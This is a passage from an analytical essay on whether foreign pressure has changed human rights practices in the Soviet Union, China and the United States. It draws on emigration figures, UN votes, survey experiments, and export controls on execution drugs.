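| 1971 | 13.1 | 1978 | 28.9 | 1985 | 1.2 |
| 1972 | 31.7 | 1979 | 51.4 | 1986 | 0.9 |
| 1973 | 34.8 | 1980 | 21.5 | 1987 | 8.2 |
| 1974 | 20.6 | 1981 | 9.5 | 1988 | 19.0 |
| 1975 | 13.2 | 1982 | 2.7 | 1989 | 69.5 |
| 1976 | 14.3 | 1983 | 1.3 | 1990 | 200.2 |
| 1977 | 16.8 | 1984 | 0.9 | 1991 | 191.0 |

Emigration was already high before the law passed. It fell in 1974, while Congress was still debating the amendment, and again in 1975, the first year the law applied. It then almost quadrupled by 1979 and fell by 98 per cent by 1986. The law stayed the same from 1975 to 1986, so it cannot by itself explain such large changes.

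The general state of U.S.-Soviet relations fits the changes in Jewish emigration better, though not perfectly. *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations*, an article by the Jewish news agency JTA, records the common view that emigration slumped in 1980 because Carter objected to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. But in an earlier JTA article, *Report on Soviet Jewish Emigration*, American researchers infer from the monthly figures that Soviet leaders had decided on the cut in the summer of 1979, before the invasion.

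The amendment may have given Moscow a reason to allow emigration only when Congress seemed likely to lift the restriction, which was more plausible in 1979 than in 1984. If so, it worked only when relations were already good. Moscow could also get trade elsewhere, since Western Europe, and West Germany in particular, supplied far more of it than the United States did. Emigration peaked in 1990 and 1991 because the Soviet economy was in severe crisis and people wanted to leave.

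Nor was every exit visa a concession. The CIA listed encouraging emigration among the KGB's methods of silencing dissent.

### The psychiatrists' campaign

Soviet officials sometimes confined dissidents to mental hospitals instead of prisons. The activist Vladimir Bukovsky smuggled out the medical histories of six of them, but a world congress of psychiatrists in Mexico refused to examine the papers. Western specialists later examined former inmates who had emigrated and found them sane. In January 1977 a few people connected with the Moscow Helsinki Group set up a commission to document the practice. One of its consultants, the psychiatrist Alexander Voloshanovich, examined 27 people in confinement and found no medical grounds for holding any of them.

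This evidence reached the next world congress, in Honolulu in 1977, and this time the delegates condemned the Soviet Union. Alexeyeva credits the commission with unusual success. It quickly won the release of several patients, and after two years of effort it won the release of Yuri Belov, who had spent seven years in hospitals. In October 1978 the Soviet psychiatric society felt obliged to investigate Voloshanovich's cases, and a few more patients went free.

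The state then dismantled the commission, as it had the Helsinki groups. Voloshanovich had to emigrate, and according to RFE/RL his successor, Anatoly Koryagin, was sentenced to seven years in prison and five of exile. In 1983 the Soviet society resigned from the World Psychiatric Association before a congress that was likely to suspend or expel it. It rejoined in 1989, after Soviet delegates conceded that political abuse had taken place.

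The Soviet government gave up little by releasing individuals, so its response to this pressure fits the expectation that a great power may yield on small matters. The pressure was also unusually direct, because foreign psychiatrists applied it to Soviet psychiatrists, who had professional reputations to protect, through an association to which both belonged. After the Soviet psychiatrists left the association in 1983, the threat of expulsion had no force until they wanted to return.

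### The dispute over the "Helsinki effect"

In *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Thomas makes the strongest claim for the Final Act. He argues that its norms contributed directly to the end of communism by changing the agenda of East-West relations and giving opposition movements a common platform. Sarah Snyder, in *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War*, puts more weight on the activists, whose network influenced Western governments as well as Eastern ones. Both books cover the whole Soviet bloc. The argument is probably stronger for Poland and Czechoslovakia, where opposition movements survived repression, than for the Soviet Union, where the KGB had nearly destroyed them by 1982.

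Others are more cautious. Bloed (2023), in *Book review Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War*, admires Snyder's study but thinks its exclusive focus on activists may sometimes overstate their role in the changes under Gorbachev. Fried thinks the Final Act may have accelerated the end of communist rule but did not cause it. He attributes much of the collapse to economic decline. Soviet leaders had hoped that Western loans and technology would let them avoid reform, but there was never enough of either. A third explanation emphasizes Gorbachev himself. *Disparaging Gorbachev, Distorting Perestroika*, in The National Interest, defends him against writers who doubt that he wanted to end tyranny.

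Economic decline does not explain the timing well. The economy was already stagnating in the early 1980s, when Soviet leaders responded to dissent with more arrests. Foreign pressure does not explain it well either, since a decade of it had brought little relief. The obvious change in 1985 was the leader. Some of Gorbachev's largest reforms also went beyond what the outsiders were negotiating for. The conditions Zagorski lists for the Moscow conference do not include elections, yet in 1989 Soviet voters could choose between candidates for the first time in 70 years.

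Foreign pressure better explains the form of particular concessions. Orlov left the country days before a summit at which Reagan would have raised his case. Western negotiators at Vienna obtained a deadline for the reviews of exit refusals. Because activists had spent a decade documenting cases, the governments had names and demands ready when a Soviet leader who wanted to settle came to power.

Helsinki may also have shaped the reformers' thinking. In *Looking Back on the Helsinki Final Act* (1995), Anatoly Kovalev, the chief Soviet negotiator in 1975, credits the agreement's supporters inside the system with helping to bring the idea of human rights to the country, though he had reason to favor his own work. Anatoly Chernyaev, a party official who later became Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, offers similar evidence in a diary he kept at the time, where he wrote of his astonishment at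 Andropov's 1975 figures. The best evidence of an effect inside the government is Zagorski's account that by 1989 Soviet diplomats, new politicians and journalists were citing CSCE commitments against ministries that wanted to delay reform. This resembles Sikkink's insider-outsider coalition more than a simple boomerang.

Alexeyeva, however, insists that repression before 1985 would have been harsher and wider without Western opinion. Nobody can test this, but the nine months that passed before the first arrests are consistent with it.

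### Why outsiders could reach this target

The activists' main ally was a rival superpower. The Soviet government could refuse visas to American campaigners, and in 1986 it arrested an American journalist, but it had no tariff or loan it could use to punish the American economy. Washington mainly feared for arms control and détente, so presidents hesitated and Congress led. Western European governments, which had more trade at stake, were less forceful at Belgrade. The rivalry also let Soviet officials dismiss American criticism as Cold War politics, which they did for ten years.

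Moscow had also signed specific commitments, published them and agreed to regular reviews. In 1975 it wanted recognition of its borders, and by 1988 it wanted military talks and the prestige of hosting a human rights conference, all of which required Western consent. The CSCE worked by consensus, so every Western government could veto what Moscow wanted, whereas in the Security Council a great power can use its own veto to protect itself.

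Western leverage grew as the Soviet Union weakened. The largest concessions came from a government in economic trouble whose leader had decided that he needed the West. They are weaker evidence of what foreign pressure can achieve against a prosperous and confident great power, which is how the Soviet leadership saw its country in 1975.

The five test questions get different answers before and after 1986.

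| Question | 1976 to 1985 | 1986 to 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Were activists blocked at home? | Yes, by prison, exile and forced emigration | Yes at first, much less by 1989 |
| Did an ally state take up the cause? | Yes, though Congress was keener than the White House and Europe was divided | Yes, with the United States, Britain and Canada setting joint conditions |
| Did the ally have leverage, and did it use it? | Some: public criticism and a trade restriction that Moscow could live with | Yes: consent to the Moscow conference and, less directly, to military talks |
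| Did the target change? | Slightly: some hospital releases, and high emigration that Moscow then reversed | Yes in practice, while the laws lagged behind |
| Would it have changed anyway? | Repression might have been worse without foreign attention | Much of it probably would have under Gorbachev, but some prisoners and refuseniks would have waited longer |

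## Why have human rights campaigns against China mostly failed?

Foreign governments have pressed China over human rights since June 1989, when the army killed hundreds of people, and perhaps many more, while clearing protesters from the streets around Tiananmen Square. They have tried economic sanctions, UN resolutions, private talks and penalties on individual officials. China has freed some well-known prisoners and signed human rights treaties in response, but the Communist Party has kept firm control. Gruffydd-Jones (2022) judges in *Hostile Forces*, a study of how the Party handles foreign criticism, that the Party entered the 2020s as intolerant of challenges as ever.

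### A trade threat that expired

Within weeks of the Tiananmen killings in June 1989, the United States suspended arms sales, the European Community agreed an arms embargo, and Japan and the World Bank held back new loans. Governments soon began to soften their response. President George H. W. Bush secretly sent his national security adviser to Beijing that July, and Japan resumed lending in late 1990. By then the Chinese government had ended martial law, released several hundred detainees and let the dissident physicist Fang Lizhi leave the American embassy, where he had sheltered for a year. The arms restrictions remained, but they did little harm to Chinese exporters.

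Many in Congress thought Bush had repaired relations too quickly, and they turned to trade. The Jackson-Vanik amendment also covered China, which paid normal American tariffs only if the president renewed its "most-favored-nation" status each year. In May 1993 President Clinton said that the next renewal would depend on significant progress on human rights (Public Papers of the Presidents (1993)). In his order, he cited the concern of Congress and the American people (American Presidency Project, *Executive Order 12850*). According to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that disliked the policy, China had to improve on emigration, exports of goods made by prisoners, the treatment of prisoners, Tibet and foreign radio broadcasts.

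On 26 May 1994 Clinton renewed the tariffs anyway and dropped the condition. In *The President's News Conference* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994), he conceded that China had not made significant progress overall. China had settled the outstanding emigration cases, released some prominent dissidents, supplied information on Tibetan prisoners and agreed on a procedure for disputes about prison labour. Clinton kept the 1989 sanctions and banned imports of Chinese guns and ammunition. National Security Adviser Anthony Lake argued at a briefing that the condition had brought some progress but could achieve no more (White House, 1994).

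China had far more sales to lose than the United States did. According to The Independent, the United States sold China about $8 billion of goods a year and bought about $31 billion. But American exporters lobbied hard for renewal, and Clinton cited 150,000 jobs that depended on them, though he denied giving in to business. He also wanted China's help over North Korea's nuclear programme, and he told reporters that "no other nation agreed with us." Chinese leaders therefore had good reason to doubt the threat. Because Clinton never carried it out, we cannot tell from this episode what they would have done if they had lost the American market. Congress gave up the yearly review in 2000, as China prepared to join the World Trade Organization.

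### Votes in Geneva

The UN Human Rights Commission gave Western governments an easier way to put pressure on China. From 1990, according to *Chinese Diplomacy, Western Hypocrisy and the U.N. Human Rights Commission*, a Human Rights Watch report, they proposed mildly worded resolutions on China. China's friends on the Commission, notably Pakistan, responded with a "no-action motion", a procedural vote that blocked a resolution before any debate.

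The 1997 figures below come from a newspaper report on Bahá'í Library Online, the 1999 figures from Human Rights Watch's *Rights Group Deplores UN China Move* (2000), and the 2000 figures from The Washington Times (2000). The 2001 figures come from Human Rights Watch's *China Geneva Resolution Killed* (2001), and the 2004 figures from *U.N. Rights Commission Shelves Motion Criticizing China* (2004).

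| Year | Subject of the vote | With China | Against China | Abstained or absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Resolution criticising China | 21 | 20 | 12 |
| 1997 | No-action motion | 27 | 17 | 9 |
| 1999 | No-action motion | 22 | 17 | 14 |
| 2000 | No-action motion | 22 | 18 | 13 |
| 2001 | No-action motion | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2004 | No-action motion | 28 | 16 | 9 |
| 2022 | Proposal to debate Xinjiang | 19 | 17 | 11 |

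The campaign came closest in 1995, when the European Union tabled the resolution (Hansard (1995)) and the no-action motion failed for the first time. Poland's vote helped to defeat the motion. Li Peng, the Chinese premier, had written to the Polish prime minister to thank him for his support in 1994, ask for more and repeat an offer to promote Poland for a Security Council seat. Poland voted against China after a Warsaw newspaper exposed the offer, according to Human Rights Watch. The resolution then lost by one vote because, according to The Independent, Russia switched sides. An American official told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that the result was still a powerful signal that no country could block scrutiny of its record.

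China blocked scrutiny again in 1996. Senior Chinese leaders had toured African states that sat on the Commission, and every member they visited backed the no-action motion. Human Rights Watch found that American officials held few high-level meetings with African members over the same months, and that China was not on the agenda at those meetings.

The Western group split in 1997. France, Germany, Italy and Spain would not back the usual European resolution, so Denmark sponsored it, and Chinese officials threatened Danish trade. That May, President Jacques Chirac of France visited Beijing and returned with a large Airbus order. In 1999 the EU and China's other main trading partners refused to co-sponsor an American resolution. Human Rights Watch's *China Vote Undermines Commission* (1999) also blames Washington for committing to the resolution only five weeks before the vote.

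Washington also made bargains with China. It sponsored no resolution in 1998, after China had sent Wei Jingsheng, its best-known dissident, into exile in the United States. In March 2005 it announced that it would not sponsor one that year, within days of China's release of Rebiya Kadeer, a jailed Uyghur businesswoman. These bargains freed people whom the Chinese authorities might have held for years, but they also taught the authorities that releasing one prisoner could prevent a resolution.

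By 2022 campaigners were asking for much less. Since 2017 the Chinese authorities had detained an estimated one million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, in the north-western region of Xinjiang. Michelle Bachelet, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, published a report on the region 13 minutes before her term ended, finding possible crimes against humanity. In October a group of governments asked the Human Rights Council, the Commission's successor, to debate the report, and the Council refused by 19 votes to 17. Kenneth Roth, who led Human Rights Watch for almost three decades, recounts the vote in ChinaFile's *China's Vulnerability to International Pressure on Human Rights Practices*, an excerpt from his memoir. Indonesia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates voted with China, while Argentina, Brazil, India, Mexico and Ukraine abstained. Xi Jinping, China's leader, reportedly called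 several heads of state to ask for their votes.

### Private talks and sanctions on officials

China preferred private talks to public resolutions, and from the mid-1990s the European Union held regular closed-door human rights dialogues with it. Katrin Kinzelbach reconstructed the meetings from 1995 to 2010 in *The EU's Human Rights Dialogue with China* (2014). She found that they achieved little, and argues that they were partly counterproductive because they gave Chinese officials practice in deflecting criticism. European governments could also cite the talks to justify no longer sponsoring resolutions.

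Western governments revived sanctions over the detentions in Xinjiang. On 22 March 2021 the EU, Britain, Canada and the United States jointly announced travel bans and asset freezes on officials they held responsible. China immediately retaliated with sanctions on European politicians, scholars and research institutes. This hurt China, because the European Parliament then froze its consideration of an investment agreement that China had spent seven years negotiating. In April 2025, amid a trade war with Washington, China lifted its sanctions on members of the Parliament, but the European sanctions on the Xinjiang officials stayed in place.

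The strongest economic measure is the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which the US Congress passed in December 2021. It bars all imports from Xinjiang unless the importer can show that forced labour played no part in making them. Roth writes that Xinjiang's exports to the United States plummeted, but that its exports to the European Union rose by a third in 2022. This weakens the law as leverage, since producers who lose one rich market can sell more to another.

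### Trade interests and fear of retaliation

One explanation for the failure is that the campaigns' allies would lose trade if they pressed China, as the United States would have in 1994. Another is that China might punish them for speaking out.

Norway is the clearest case of punishment. In 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, a writer serving an 11-year sentence in China. The committee acts independently of Norway's government, but China largely stopped buying Norwegian salmon and froze political contacts for six years. When the Dalai Lama, Tibet's exiled spiritual leader, visited Oslo in 2014, Norwegian ministers declined to meet him. In December 2016 the two governments restored relations with a joint statement in which Norway promised not to support actions that undermined China's core interests.

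China has also punished countries over matters other than human rights. It blocked Canadian canola and pork and detained two Canadians after Canada arrested a Huawei executive in 2018 at Washington's request. It raised tariffs on Australian goods after Australia called in 2020 for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. A government considering a human rights campaign can therefore expect similar retaliation. Companies face the same risk. Chinese platforms suspended broadcasts of NBA games in 2019 after one team's manager tweeted his support for protesters in Hong Kong.

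The best evidence that this fear keeps allies quiet is that more of them spoke out when campaigners reduced it. Human Rights Watch and others persuaded governments to criticise the Xinjiang detentions together, reasoning that China could not retaliate against all of them. In July 2019, 25 states signed a statement, but none dared to read it aloud at the Human Rights Council. That October, Britain read out another at the UN General Assembly and suffered no obvious harm. By October 2022, the number of signatories had reached 50.

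Yet the Party resisted before it had this power. In 1994 China was far poorer and sold the United States four times as much as it bought, but it still conceded only individual cases and procedures. Trade interests and fear kept the pressure light, while campaigners' most important demands, such as free speech and independent organisations, threatened the Party's hold on power. On the two conditions set out earlier, the allies threatened only a small loss, and the Party valued its policies very highly.

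### Few groups left to work with

A third explanation is that China lacks the domestic half of the network. The China scholar Andrew Nathan proposed in 1994 that foreign pressure had worked there only when forces inside the country were pushing in the same direction. *Hostile Forces* gives two examples of what such forces can do. After a public outcry over wrongful executions, death penalty convictions fell by about 75 per cent between 2002 and 2013. In 2015 the legislature passed a law against domestic violence, 12 years after a Chinese activist network first proposed it.

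The authorities have since made such work harder. In March 2015 they detained five young feminists who planned to hand out leaflets about sexual harassment, and in 2016 the Zhongze women's legal aid centre closed under police pressure. A law that took effect in 2017 put foreign NGOs under police supervision. In 2013 the authorities arrested the activist Cao Shunli at Beijing airport on her way to a human rights training session in Geneva, and she died in custody six months later. Groups outside the mainland are also vulnerable. China Labour Bulletin, which had documented strikes from Hong Kong for three decades, shut down in June 2025, citing a lack of money.

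The Xinjiang campaign, though, had plenty of information from Uyghur exiles, scholars using satellite images and journalists with leaked files. It lacked a constituency inside China that could turn foreign attention into domestic pressure. The Soviet case makes it hard to treat the loss of domestic groups as decisive, however, because the KGB had nearly destroyed the Helsinki groups several years before Moscow made its largest concessions.

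Foreign attention can still help individuals. *International Attention and the Treatment of Political Prisoners* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2021), as summarised in Inkstick's *Protest projection*, found that attention helps to free Chinese political prisoners only if it comes early, and that its effect has weakened over time. The World's *Protest projections* (2022) contrasts Wei Jingsheng with Liu Xiaobo. China released Wei in 1993 while Beijing was bidding for the 2000 Olympics, but police detained him again the next spring, after the bid had failed. Liu won the Nobel prize and died in custody in 2017.

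### When criticism helps the government

The fourth explanation is that foreign criticism makes Chinese people more satisfied with the policy under attack. If so, the Party has a reason to publicise some of it. For *Citizens and Condemnation*, Gruffydd-Jones (2018) collected 1,337 instances of foreign human rights pressure on China between 1979 and 2011 and found that the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, had reported 228 of them, about one in six.

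After controlling for coverage in the *New York Times*, the newspaper was about twice as likely to report American criticism as criticism from other Western countries, and about 11 times as likely to report it as criticism from non-Western ones. It almost never reported criticism that revealed a specific abuse. In the four weeks after a diplomatic or military incident with the United States, it reported about five times as much American pressure as at other times. When Turkish ministers called the 2009 crackdown in Xinjiang genocide, it did not report the accusation.

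Gruffydd-Jones tested how Chinese people respond to foreign criticism in an online survey experiment in early 2016. He randomly assigned 1,200 people to three groups. One group read that an American spokeswoman had criticised the state of women's rights in China, another read the same criticism from the African Union, and the control group read neither. He then asked whether women's rights in China were good enough and whether the respondents would sign a petition to improve them.

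- American criticism made people 6.6 percentage points less likely than the control group to say that women's rights were not good enough, and 7.7 points less willing to sign. For comparison, the gap between men and women on the question about women's rights was about 12 points.
- African Union criticism had no measurable effect in either direction.
- When the American spokeswoman added that the government's leaders were to blame, and not the Chinese people, the backlash disappeared.

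In a 2018 experiment, 1,211 people read a news story about the closure of a fictional women's centre. Of those who read a plain account, 67.5 per cent "liked" a social media post calling for the centre to reopen. When the story focused on American demands to reopen the centre, respondents were 9.5 percentage points less willing to like the post and 12.4 points less likely to choose a women's group for a donation. The backlash was larger when the centre's name included Tibet. It was strongest among patriotic but liberal, urban and well-educated people, who would otherwise have been the most likely to support Chinese feminists.

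Random assignment makes it likely that the wording caused the differences, but the surveys measured citizens' opinions on one relatively safe subject, right after they read a short text. Gruffydd-Jones accepts that news of torture might produce a different reaction, and says that research ethics ruled out asking about it. The experiments may explain why foreign pressure rarely adds to pressure at home, but they don't explain why leaders resist in the first place, since the Party can refuse a foreign demand without citizens' approval. Clinton offered a related reason in 1994, when he argued that a great country hesitates to take even a right step if it seems to be obeying outsiders.

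Gruffydd-Jones advises that neutral states should lead the criticism and aim it at specific abuses and leaders. But Chinese media seldom report that kind of criticism, so neutral critics may avoid a backlash largely because few Chinese people hear them.

Gruffydd-Jones and Terman (2019), in *Human Rights Shaming, Domestic Activism, and Nationalist Backlash*, found that foreign shaming raised nationalist feeling among Americans too, so the reaction is not unique to China. A newer experiment suggests that Chinese propaganda can also backfire. Gruffydd-Jones (2025), in *Call me by your name*, studied how news of American abuses affects people in authoritarian states. According to PoliSciData's *U.S. Rights Abuses Strengthen Support for Minority Rights in China*, reading about racial discrimination in the United States made Chinese respondents more critical of their own country's treatment of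 minorities.

### The case that Beijing is vulnerable

Roth draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He argues that a government without elections needs foreign recognition as a substitute, to suggest to its own people that everyone else accepts its rule. In his view, Xi would not have telephoned heads of state about a non-binding debate if criticism did no damage. Hendrix and Wong's *When Is the Pen Truly Mighty?* (2012) gives him some statistical support, finding that autocracies are more sensitive to international shaming than democracies.

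Gruffydd-Jones partly agrees. In the University of Kent's *Why non-western voices are key to addressing human rights violations in China*, he says that criticism from Western countries alone does the Party little harm and may even help it at home. Criticism from the UN is harder to dismiss as an American plot, especially when non-Western states join in, and Chinese media barely mentioned Bachelet's report. The two men therefore disagree mostly about Western criticism, which Roth welcomes as pressure on the leadership and Gruffydd-Jones worries may help the Party at home.

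Xinjiang is the best evidence for Roth's view. China first denied that the camps existed, then called them vocational training centres, and in December 2019 announced that all the "trainees" had graduated. The political scientist Jan Švec traced these shifts through official documents and state media in an article for *Modern China*. According to a summary by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), he argues that exposure pushed Beijing to retreat. The December announcement came days after ICIJ published leaked camp documents, and some changes began before any major sanctions.

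ICIJ is reporting on its own influence here, and Švec says he cannot rule out two other causes. Washington had been threatening sanctions since at least 2018, and Chinese officials may have decided that the security threat had passed. The retreat was also partial. Roth notes that the authorities moved some detainees into an expanded prison system and others into forced labour. Exposure probably helped end the most visible form of the policy, but Human Rights Watch estimated in mid-2022 that nearly half a million Uyghurs and other Turkic people were still in prison.

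### The test ban and the Darfur campaign

China has sometimes changed its policies when doing so did not threaten Party rule. By 1996 the United States had carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests and China fewer than fifty, so a global ban would keep China behind the United States in warhead design. China still stopped testing that July and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September, on the day it opened for signature. In *Social States* (2008), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argues that threats and side payments cannot explain the decision. He attributes it largely to concern for China's image, particularly among the developing countries that China claimed to represent and that wanted the treaty.

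Johnston's explanation is plausible, partly because the material pressure was slight. Japan suspended some grants in 1995 over Chinese tests but left its much larger loans in place. Chinese scientists also had contacts with foreign arms control experts through professional bodies, a route that did not rely on governments. But China finished a last series of tests before it signed, won a voting rule that makes inspections harder to order, and has never ratified the treaty. China's leaders may have felt that the concession would do them little harm.

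The Darfur campaign tried to influence China's foreign policy. Since 2003 Sudan's government and allied militias had killed huge numbers of civilians there. China bought most of Sudan's oil, sold it weapons and protected it in the Security Council. In March 2007 the American actor Mia Farrow and her son Ronan called the coming Beijing Games the "Genocide Olympics" in the *Wall Street Journal*. They also criticised the film director Steven Spielberg, an artistic adviser for the opening ceremony, who then wrote to President Hu Jintao. In May China appointed a special envoy for Darfur. In July it voted to send a joint UN and African Union peacekeeping force, after abstaining on a similar resolution the year before.

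Chinese diplomats had been urging Sudan to accept peacekeepers since late 2006, and Hu raised the subject in Khartoum the month before the Farrows' article, so the campaign probably sped up a change already under way. China kept buying Sudan's oil and selling it arms, and Spielberg resigned in February 2008, saying China should be doing more. The campaigners had a deadline and an event that China badly wanted to go well, much as Western governments had when Moscow wanted to host its human rights conference.

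Both cases fit the explanations based on allies' costs and on the Party's own priorities. Governments could criticise nuclear tests without giving up trade, and the Darfur campaigners bypassed governments by embarrassing a film director and the Games' sponsors. The lack of domestic groups mattered little because neither campaign relied on them. The test ban also fits the finding about who does the criticising, because China regarded many of the countries that wanted the ban as friends. The Darfur campaign fits that finding less well, since its leaders were Americans.

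| Question | Human rights in China since 1989 | Test ban, 1996 | Darfur, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were activists blocked at home? | Yes, and more tightly since 2015 | There was no public campaign in China to block | No: the leading campaigners were Americans, free to protest but with no say in Chinese policy |
| Did an ally state take up the cause? | Yes, but the United States and Europe seldom acted together | Yes, many states, including developing countries | Some Western politicians did, but private campaigners led |
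| Did the ally have leverage, and did it use it? | Washington threatened to use trade in 1994 and backed down; later sanctions were narrower | Mostly moral leverage, with a small cut in Japanese aid | Moral leverage, through the Olympics |
| Did the target change? | It released prisoners and signed treaties; it closed or converted camps in Xinjiang but kept many people in prison | Yes, it stopped testing and signed, but did not ratify | Partly: it sent an envoy and voted for peacekeepers |
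| Would it have changed anyway? | Some prisoners would probably have stayed in jail longer; the causes of the Xinjiang retreat are disputed | Perhaps later, once it had the test data it wanted | Probably, but more slowly |

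## Has foreign pressure changed how the United States treats people in its power?

Americans who object to how their government treats people can usually vote, sue and publish, so they need foreign allies less than Soviet or Chinese dissidents did. But those channels have failed some groups, including Black Southerners who could not vote, prisoners on death row and foreigners in secret prisons. Foreign pressure on behalf of these groups has had very different results. The federal system explains part of the difference. The federal government conducts foreign policy, so it has reason to care what other governments think. The states run the schools and carry out most executions, and their governors lose little by offending other governments.

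### Segregation as a Cold War embarrassment

In the 1940s, Southern states segregated schools, buses and restaurants by law and kept most Black citizens from voting, while Southern members of Congress blocked civil rights bills. In October 1947 the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the largest Black civil rights organisation, took its case to the United Nations in a petition written mainly by the scholar W. E. B. Du Bois. *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative*, by the legal historian Mary Dudziak (1988), recounts that Eleanor Roosevelt, who belonged to both the American delegation and the NAACP's board, refused to introduce the petition because she feared it would harm the country's reputation. That December the UN Commission on Human Rights rejected a Soviet proposal for an investigation. According to Dudziak, Walter White, the NAACP's executive secretary,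 thought that Britain, South Africa and even the Soviet Union feared a precedent that would let the UN examine their own conduct.

In 1951 the Civil Rights Congress, a left-wing group, submitted a second petition, which accused the United States of genocide and documented 153 killings. The UN again did nothing. The American embassy in Paris asked William Patterson, who had submitted the petition there, to surrender his passport, and officials seized it when he came home.

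Neither petition found an ally state, so on a strict reading the boomerang failed. Foreign newspapers had more effect, because American embassies reported what they printed. In November 1947 a hotel in Biloxi, Mississippi, refused to house Haiti's agriculture minister with the other conference guests. Haiti's ambassador protested, and the Haitian press asked how Americans could speak of democracy. By 1949 the embassy in Moscow listed race among the main themes of Soviet propaganda about the United States. Diplomats tended to dismiss criticism from papers they considered leftist. But when a conservative Greek journalist who generally liked the United States wrote that its Achilles heel was black, the embassy in Athens treated her view as sincere. This fits Terman and Voeten's finding that criticism from friends counts for more. Soviet criticism still mattered, because Washington and Moscow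 were competing for support in Asia and Africa.

President Truman could not get civil rights laws through Congress, so his administration turned to the courts. From 1948 the Justice Department filed friend-of-the-court briefs, which are written arguments from someone who is not a party to the case, in support of Black plaintiffs. In December 1952 it filed one in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the challenge to segregated schools. According to *Brown as a Cold War Case* (Dudziak 2004), the department's only stated reason for taking part in these cases was that segregation harmed foreign relations. Its lawyers quoted Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who called discrimination "a source of constant embarrassment". On 17 May 1954 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. Within an hour the Voice of America, the government's foreign radio service,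 was broadcasting the news to Eastern Europe.

The foreign audience's influence on the ruling is harder to measure. Dudziak presents the Cold War as one critical motive for the Truman administration, alongside moral conviction and the votes of Black citizens in Northern cities. She wrote in 1988 that she was not arguing that it determined the justices' votes, but her later article shows that some of them had thought about it. When Justice William Douglas visited India in 1950, the first question he faced was why America tolerated lynching. This is evidence that he was aware of foreign criticism, but it cannot show how he would have voted otherwise. The legal scholar Derrick Bell goes further in *Brown as an Anticommunist Decision*, treating Cold War concerns as the motive for the ruling, though he also believes that postwar progress on civil rights would have come without the ruling.

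Anticommunism also helped segregationists. Briker and Driver show in *Brown and Red* that segregationists sincerely considered their cause a Cold War necessity. They attacked integration as the work of an overbearing central government and accused civil rights activists of communist ties. The government's hunt for communists ruined the lives of some of those activists. The rivalry with Moscow gave the federal government a reason to act against segregation, but it did not push the whole country the same way.

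The pressure also stopped working once foreign coverage turned favorable. In 1955 the Supreme Court let Southern districts desegregate without a fixed deadline. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent troops to escort nine Black students into a high school in Little Rock, Arkansas, and the foreign press praised him. Arkansas then passed a "pupil placement" law that let officials keep schools largely segregated through paperwork. When the Court upheld such laws, the newspapers that had covered Little Rock in detail did not report it. Dudziak concludes that the government had protected the image of American democracy without desegregating the schools. Chinese authorities made a similar partial retreat in Xinjiang, closing or converting the most visible camps but continuing to hold many of the prisoners.

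State officials were harder to influence from abroad. In 1946 a Mississippi court sentenced two Black 14-year-olds, Charles Trudell and James Lewis, to death for murdering their white employer. By mid-January 1947 the American embassy in London had received 302 protests, some with hundreds of signatures, and three members of Parliament had telegraphed Truman. The British foreign secretary declined to intervene in what he called a domestic matter. Mississippi's governor refused clemency, and the state electrocuted both boys that July.

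### Export controls on execution drugs

Europeans had opposed the American death penalty for decades without much effect on the states that used it. In 2010 they found that those states needed a drug from abroad. Most executions then began with an injection of sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic, and its only American manufacturer, Hospira, had run out. According to *Uncle Sam's Drug-Seeking Behavior*, by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), six states got theirs from Dream Pharma, a tiny company that shared its London premises with a driving school. The ACLU credits the British human rights group Reprieve with exposing the trade.

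What followed came close to a textbook case of the boomerang pattern. American prisoners facing execution joined a legal challenge in London to make the British government stop the exports. Ministers first refused, but in November 2010 they restricted sales of thiopental to the United States, and in April 2011 they added other execution drugs. Hospira had planned to resume production at a plant in Italy, but it abandoned the product because it could not give Italian authorities the guarantee they wanted that none of the drug would reach an execution chamber. In December 2011 the European Union extended its controls to thiopental and similar sedatives. The law professor Rebecca Dresser explains in Washington University in St. Louis' *Could obstacles to lethal injection lead to an end to the death penalty?* that exporters then needed a slow official review for every shipment of a drug with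 both medical and lethal uses.

States switched to pentobarbital, a sedative sold by the Danish company Lundbeck. The company objected to Oklahoma's use of it but told Scientific American, for the article *Death-Row Drug Dilemma*, that it had no legal way to control what buyers did with the drug. Within months, however, it began requiring distributors to refuse orders from prisons. Other manufacturers later imposed similar terms, including the American company Pfizer in 2016.

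The clearest case of a foreign threat changing an American official's decision came in October 2013. Missouri planned to execute a prisoner with propofol, an anaesthetic that American hospitals bought mostly from Europe. If the execution had gone ahead, the EU might have restricted exports of propofol too, and surgical patients across the United States would have suffered. Doctors protested, and the governor postponed the execution. The EU's export controls had made a prison's purchase a problem for hospitals, which had far more influence over the governor than European diplomats did.

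Missouri resumed executions the next month with pentobarbital from a compounding pharmacy, which mixes drugs to order. Other states did the same and passed laws to keep their suppliers secret. Riley argues in *Navigating the new era of assisted suicide and execution drugs* that the manufacturers' refusals pushed states towards unregulated and dangerous alternatives, and that the same shortage affected patients seeking a legal assisted death. Some states tried midazolam, a weaker sedative. Oklahoma used it in 2014 to execute Clayton Lockett, who writhed and groaned and died 43 minutes after the execution began.

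Other states changed their execution method. Alabama first used nitrogen gas in January 2024. Louisiana, which had gone 15 years without an execution because it could not get drugs, adopted nitrogen in 2025, according to Death Penalty Focus' *14 people have been executed in eight states so far this year*. South Carolina, which also could not get drugs, resumed executions in 2024 after passing a secrecy law and executed a prisoner by firing squad in March 2025. Idaho made the firing squad its main method on 1 July 2026 and spent almost $1 million on a new execution chamber. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Alabama's nitrogen procedure was unconstitutionally cruel, and the state said it would instead use lethal injection to execute the prisoner who had sued.

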